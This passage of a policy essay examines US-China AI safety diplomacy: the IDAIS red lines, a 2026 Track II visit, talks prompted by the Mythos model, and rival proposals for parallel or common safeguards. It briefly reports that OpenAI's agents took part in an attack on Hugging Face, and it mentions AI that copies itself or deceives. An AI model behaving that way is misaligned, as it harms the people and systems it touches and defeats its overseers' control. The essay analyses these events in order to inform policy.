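On the second day of the March 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though polite hosts would probably do so anyway. The organisers did not name the officials or their ministries, so outsiders can't check whether any of them later worked on AI policy.

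Some later Chinese wording resembles the red lines, such as Framework 2.0's warning about AI that copies itself, but Chinese drafters knew these ideas before the scientists presented the red lines. TC260's standard for generative AI, dated 29 February 2024, had already raised self-copying and deception ten days before the meeting began. Chinese signatories may have introduced the ideas earlier through their advisory posts, but then the joint meeting was not the cause. China has also not adopted the statement's most demanding proposal, to tie market access to international audits.

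### Six days in April 2026

In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their visit to Shanghai and Beijing from 22 to 28 April to discuss loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies for spotting early warning signs. Karson Elmgren, who had also studied CnAISDA, spoke about ways to monitor systems too complex for humans to supervise unaided. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued for restraint, drawing on Western and Confucian philosophy. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, company representatives and officials.

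The visit ended about two weeks before the summit, too late to put AI on the agenda. Kelly and colleagues note that the Wall Street Journal confirmed while they were still in China that the presidents would discuss it. Bessent's account of the outcome was about non-state actors and did not mention the visitors' subject. Before the summit, the Wall Street Journal reported plans for regular meetings on several risks, including unexpected behaviour in AI models, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. That risk is closer to the visitors' concern, but neither account links the plans to their trip.

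Kelly and colleagues claim only to have tested ideas, built relationships and looked for common ground. Kelly served on the National Security Council staff and Beall worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, so what they told former colleagues in Washington may have mattered more than their speeches in Shanghai, though those conversations are even harder to trace.

### What Mythos and the Hugging Face attack explain

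Officials said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that alarm in both capitals over the Mythos model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. The report also quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue. The team "didn't seem particularly interested", but by May 2026 that had "all changed in the past few weeks". Expert advice alone had not persuaded the administration, which became interested only after the model frightened officials.

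Mythos also helps to explain why finance officials took charge. The model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the flaws in their software, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Bessent also said there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead in AI, whereas the scientists' statements do not make cooperation depend on which country is ahead.

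The governments' emphasis changed after the attack on Hugging Face in July, possibly because of it. In May, Bessent had talked about criminals and terrorists. By September, the governments were discussing AI incidents more generally, and *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". OpenAI's agents had shown that a dangerous attack could begin inside a leading company, without any outside criminal. But officials were already discussing a channel before the May summit, so the idea can't have come from the attack. At most, the attack made the channel more urgent and broadened its purpose, and the only evidence for that is the order of events.

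When officials wanted a way to communicate about AI incidents, experts had one ready. Xiao Qian had proposed one in May, warning that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence. Scientists' work also appears in an essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy think tank, published just before the summit. AI Safety in China reports that the essay cites both the International AI Safety Report and Mythos to argue that the two countries must manage AI's risks. Bengio's report may have helped the essay's writers understand the danger, even if Mythos prompted them to write.

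Gene editing followed a similar pattern. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. The Chinese government punished him, banned unauthorised editing of inherited genes and created a national ethics committee. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, uses the case to show that shared scientific standards can bring the two countries' rules closer together. It also suggests that a scandal may have to come first. AI scientists have a harder task because they do not yet agree on many rules as clear as a ban on editing embryos.

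Governments also influence experts. Chan said at a Brookings event in October that official talks matter because of the "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Chinese and American researchers have more contact after the September agreement, the governments may deserve much of the credit.

### Safety in parallel or a common baseline

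*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would build its own safeguards for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would exchange limited information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, and thinks the most important decisions will be domestic.

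Sheehan's plan does not depend on trust. If Chinese officials say that they test for a certain risk, Americans can't take their word for it, but by asking detailed questions they would soon find out whether the officials had thought seriously about the problem. Without such contact, each side is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. Sheehan also thinks that the United States could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, without copying its controls on speech.

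Knight and Singer want more agreement on method. Leading scientists and laboratories would first agree on a list of severe dangers to both countries, building on the International AI Safety Report. Technical experts would then work out best practices for testing models and for safeguards such as content filters. For example, they could agree on how to use a harmless compound to test whether AI helps people with different levels of expertise make a dangerous one. They would not discuss how to get the most help out of a model, or anything that requires access to its inner workings.

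To avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva, Knight and Singer propose bringing in experts who are outside government but close to it, such as members of CnAISDA. This would give scientists a formal route to officials. Knight and Singer also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could talk to each side when relations are bad.

The plans differ over whether the two countries need the same safeguards. Sheehan thinks improving safety in both countries matters far more than making their practices match. Chan's point about safety arbitrage supports a common minimum, because an attacker needs only one poorly protected model. But Chan's guidelines would not be binding, so a company could ignore them as easily as Sheehan's exchanges. The two countries may also disagree over who should write a common minimum. Bessent has spoken of taking "US best practices, US values" to the world, while Cai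 Cuihong of Fudan University says that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

### Would talks help a rival?

Critics worry that talks could give away useful knowledge. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that participants might spread information about how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally disclose capabilities. Knight and Singer suggest discussing how to run a test while keeping its contents secret. Sheehan would weigh the benefits against the risks. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. Such figures are rarely available, however, and he admits that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. In those cases he would keep the discussion general.

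The risk looks greater if Remler (2026) is right about China. *Red Lines*, Remler's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the most serious dangers of Chinese AI come from the country's political system. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and state policy aims to make civilian research available to the armed forces. On this view, an American who explains a testing method to a Chinese scientist should assume that the Chinese military could obtain it. Remler also regards China's AI safety rules as a tool of political control, which makes agreement on the word "safety" less reassuring.

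None of Remler's six recommendations involves talks with the Chinese government. They include having the US government publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and meet allies monthly to share information about Chinese AI.

Part of Remler's evidence nevertheless supports talks. He warns that anyone can download Chinese models, and that attackers can easily hijack agents built on DeepSeek's. Americans can publicise such weaknesses, but only the developers can fix them before release. Knight and Singer cite the same government tests as a reason to cooperate. Talks about safeguards would do little about Remler's other concern, the Chinese state's own use of AI for surveillance, censorship and war. Someone could therefore accept most of his report and still favour a narrow exchange on preventing misuse.

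Some former American officials think talks would serve their country's security by giving Washington insight into Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing could learn about the United States in the same way, and Chinese experts will say less if they think the Americans have come to gather intelligence.

Another objection is that talks give China time to catch up. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 9 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in May 2026 and about 3 per cent behind in early October. The governments held only one announced AI session in those months, so talks can hardly explain why the gap narrowed. Neither Sheehan nor Knight and Singer ask American companies to slow down during talks. The objection would be stronger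 if Washington paused development or sold better chips to keep the talks going. Sheehan says that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips.

Talks could also become a substitute for action, because officials who can point to a dialogue may feel less pressure to make their own companies test models. Sheehan acknowledges that good answers from Chinese officials would show that they understand a danger but wouldn't guarantee that they will act on it. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic, but governments can also agree to those more easily without changing what they do.

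To guard against this, each government could report, at every round, a test or safeguard that its developers had adopted since the previous round. Neither side would have to reveal how the test worked. If a government had nothing to report after several rounds, the critics would have a good case for ending the talks.
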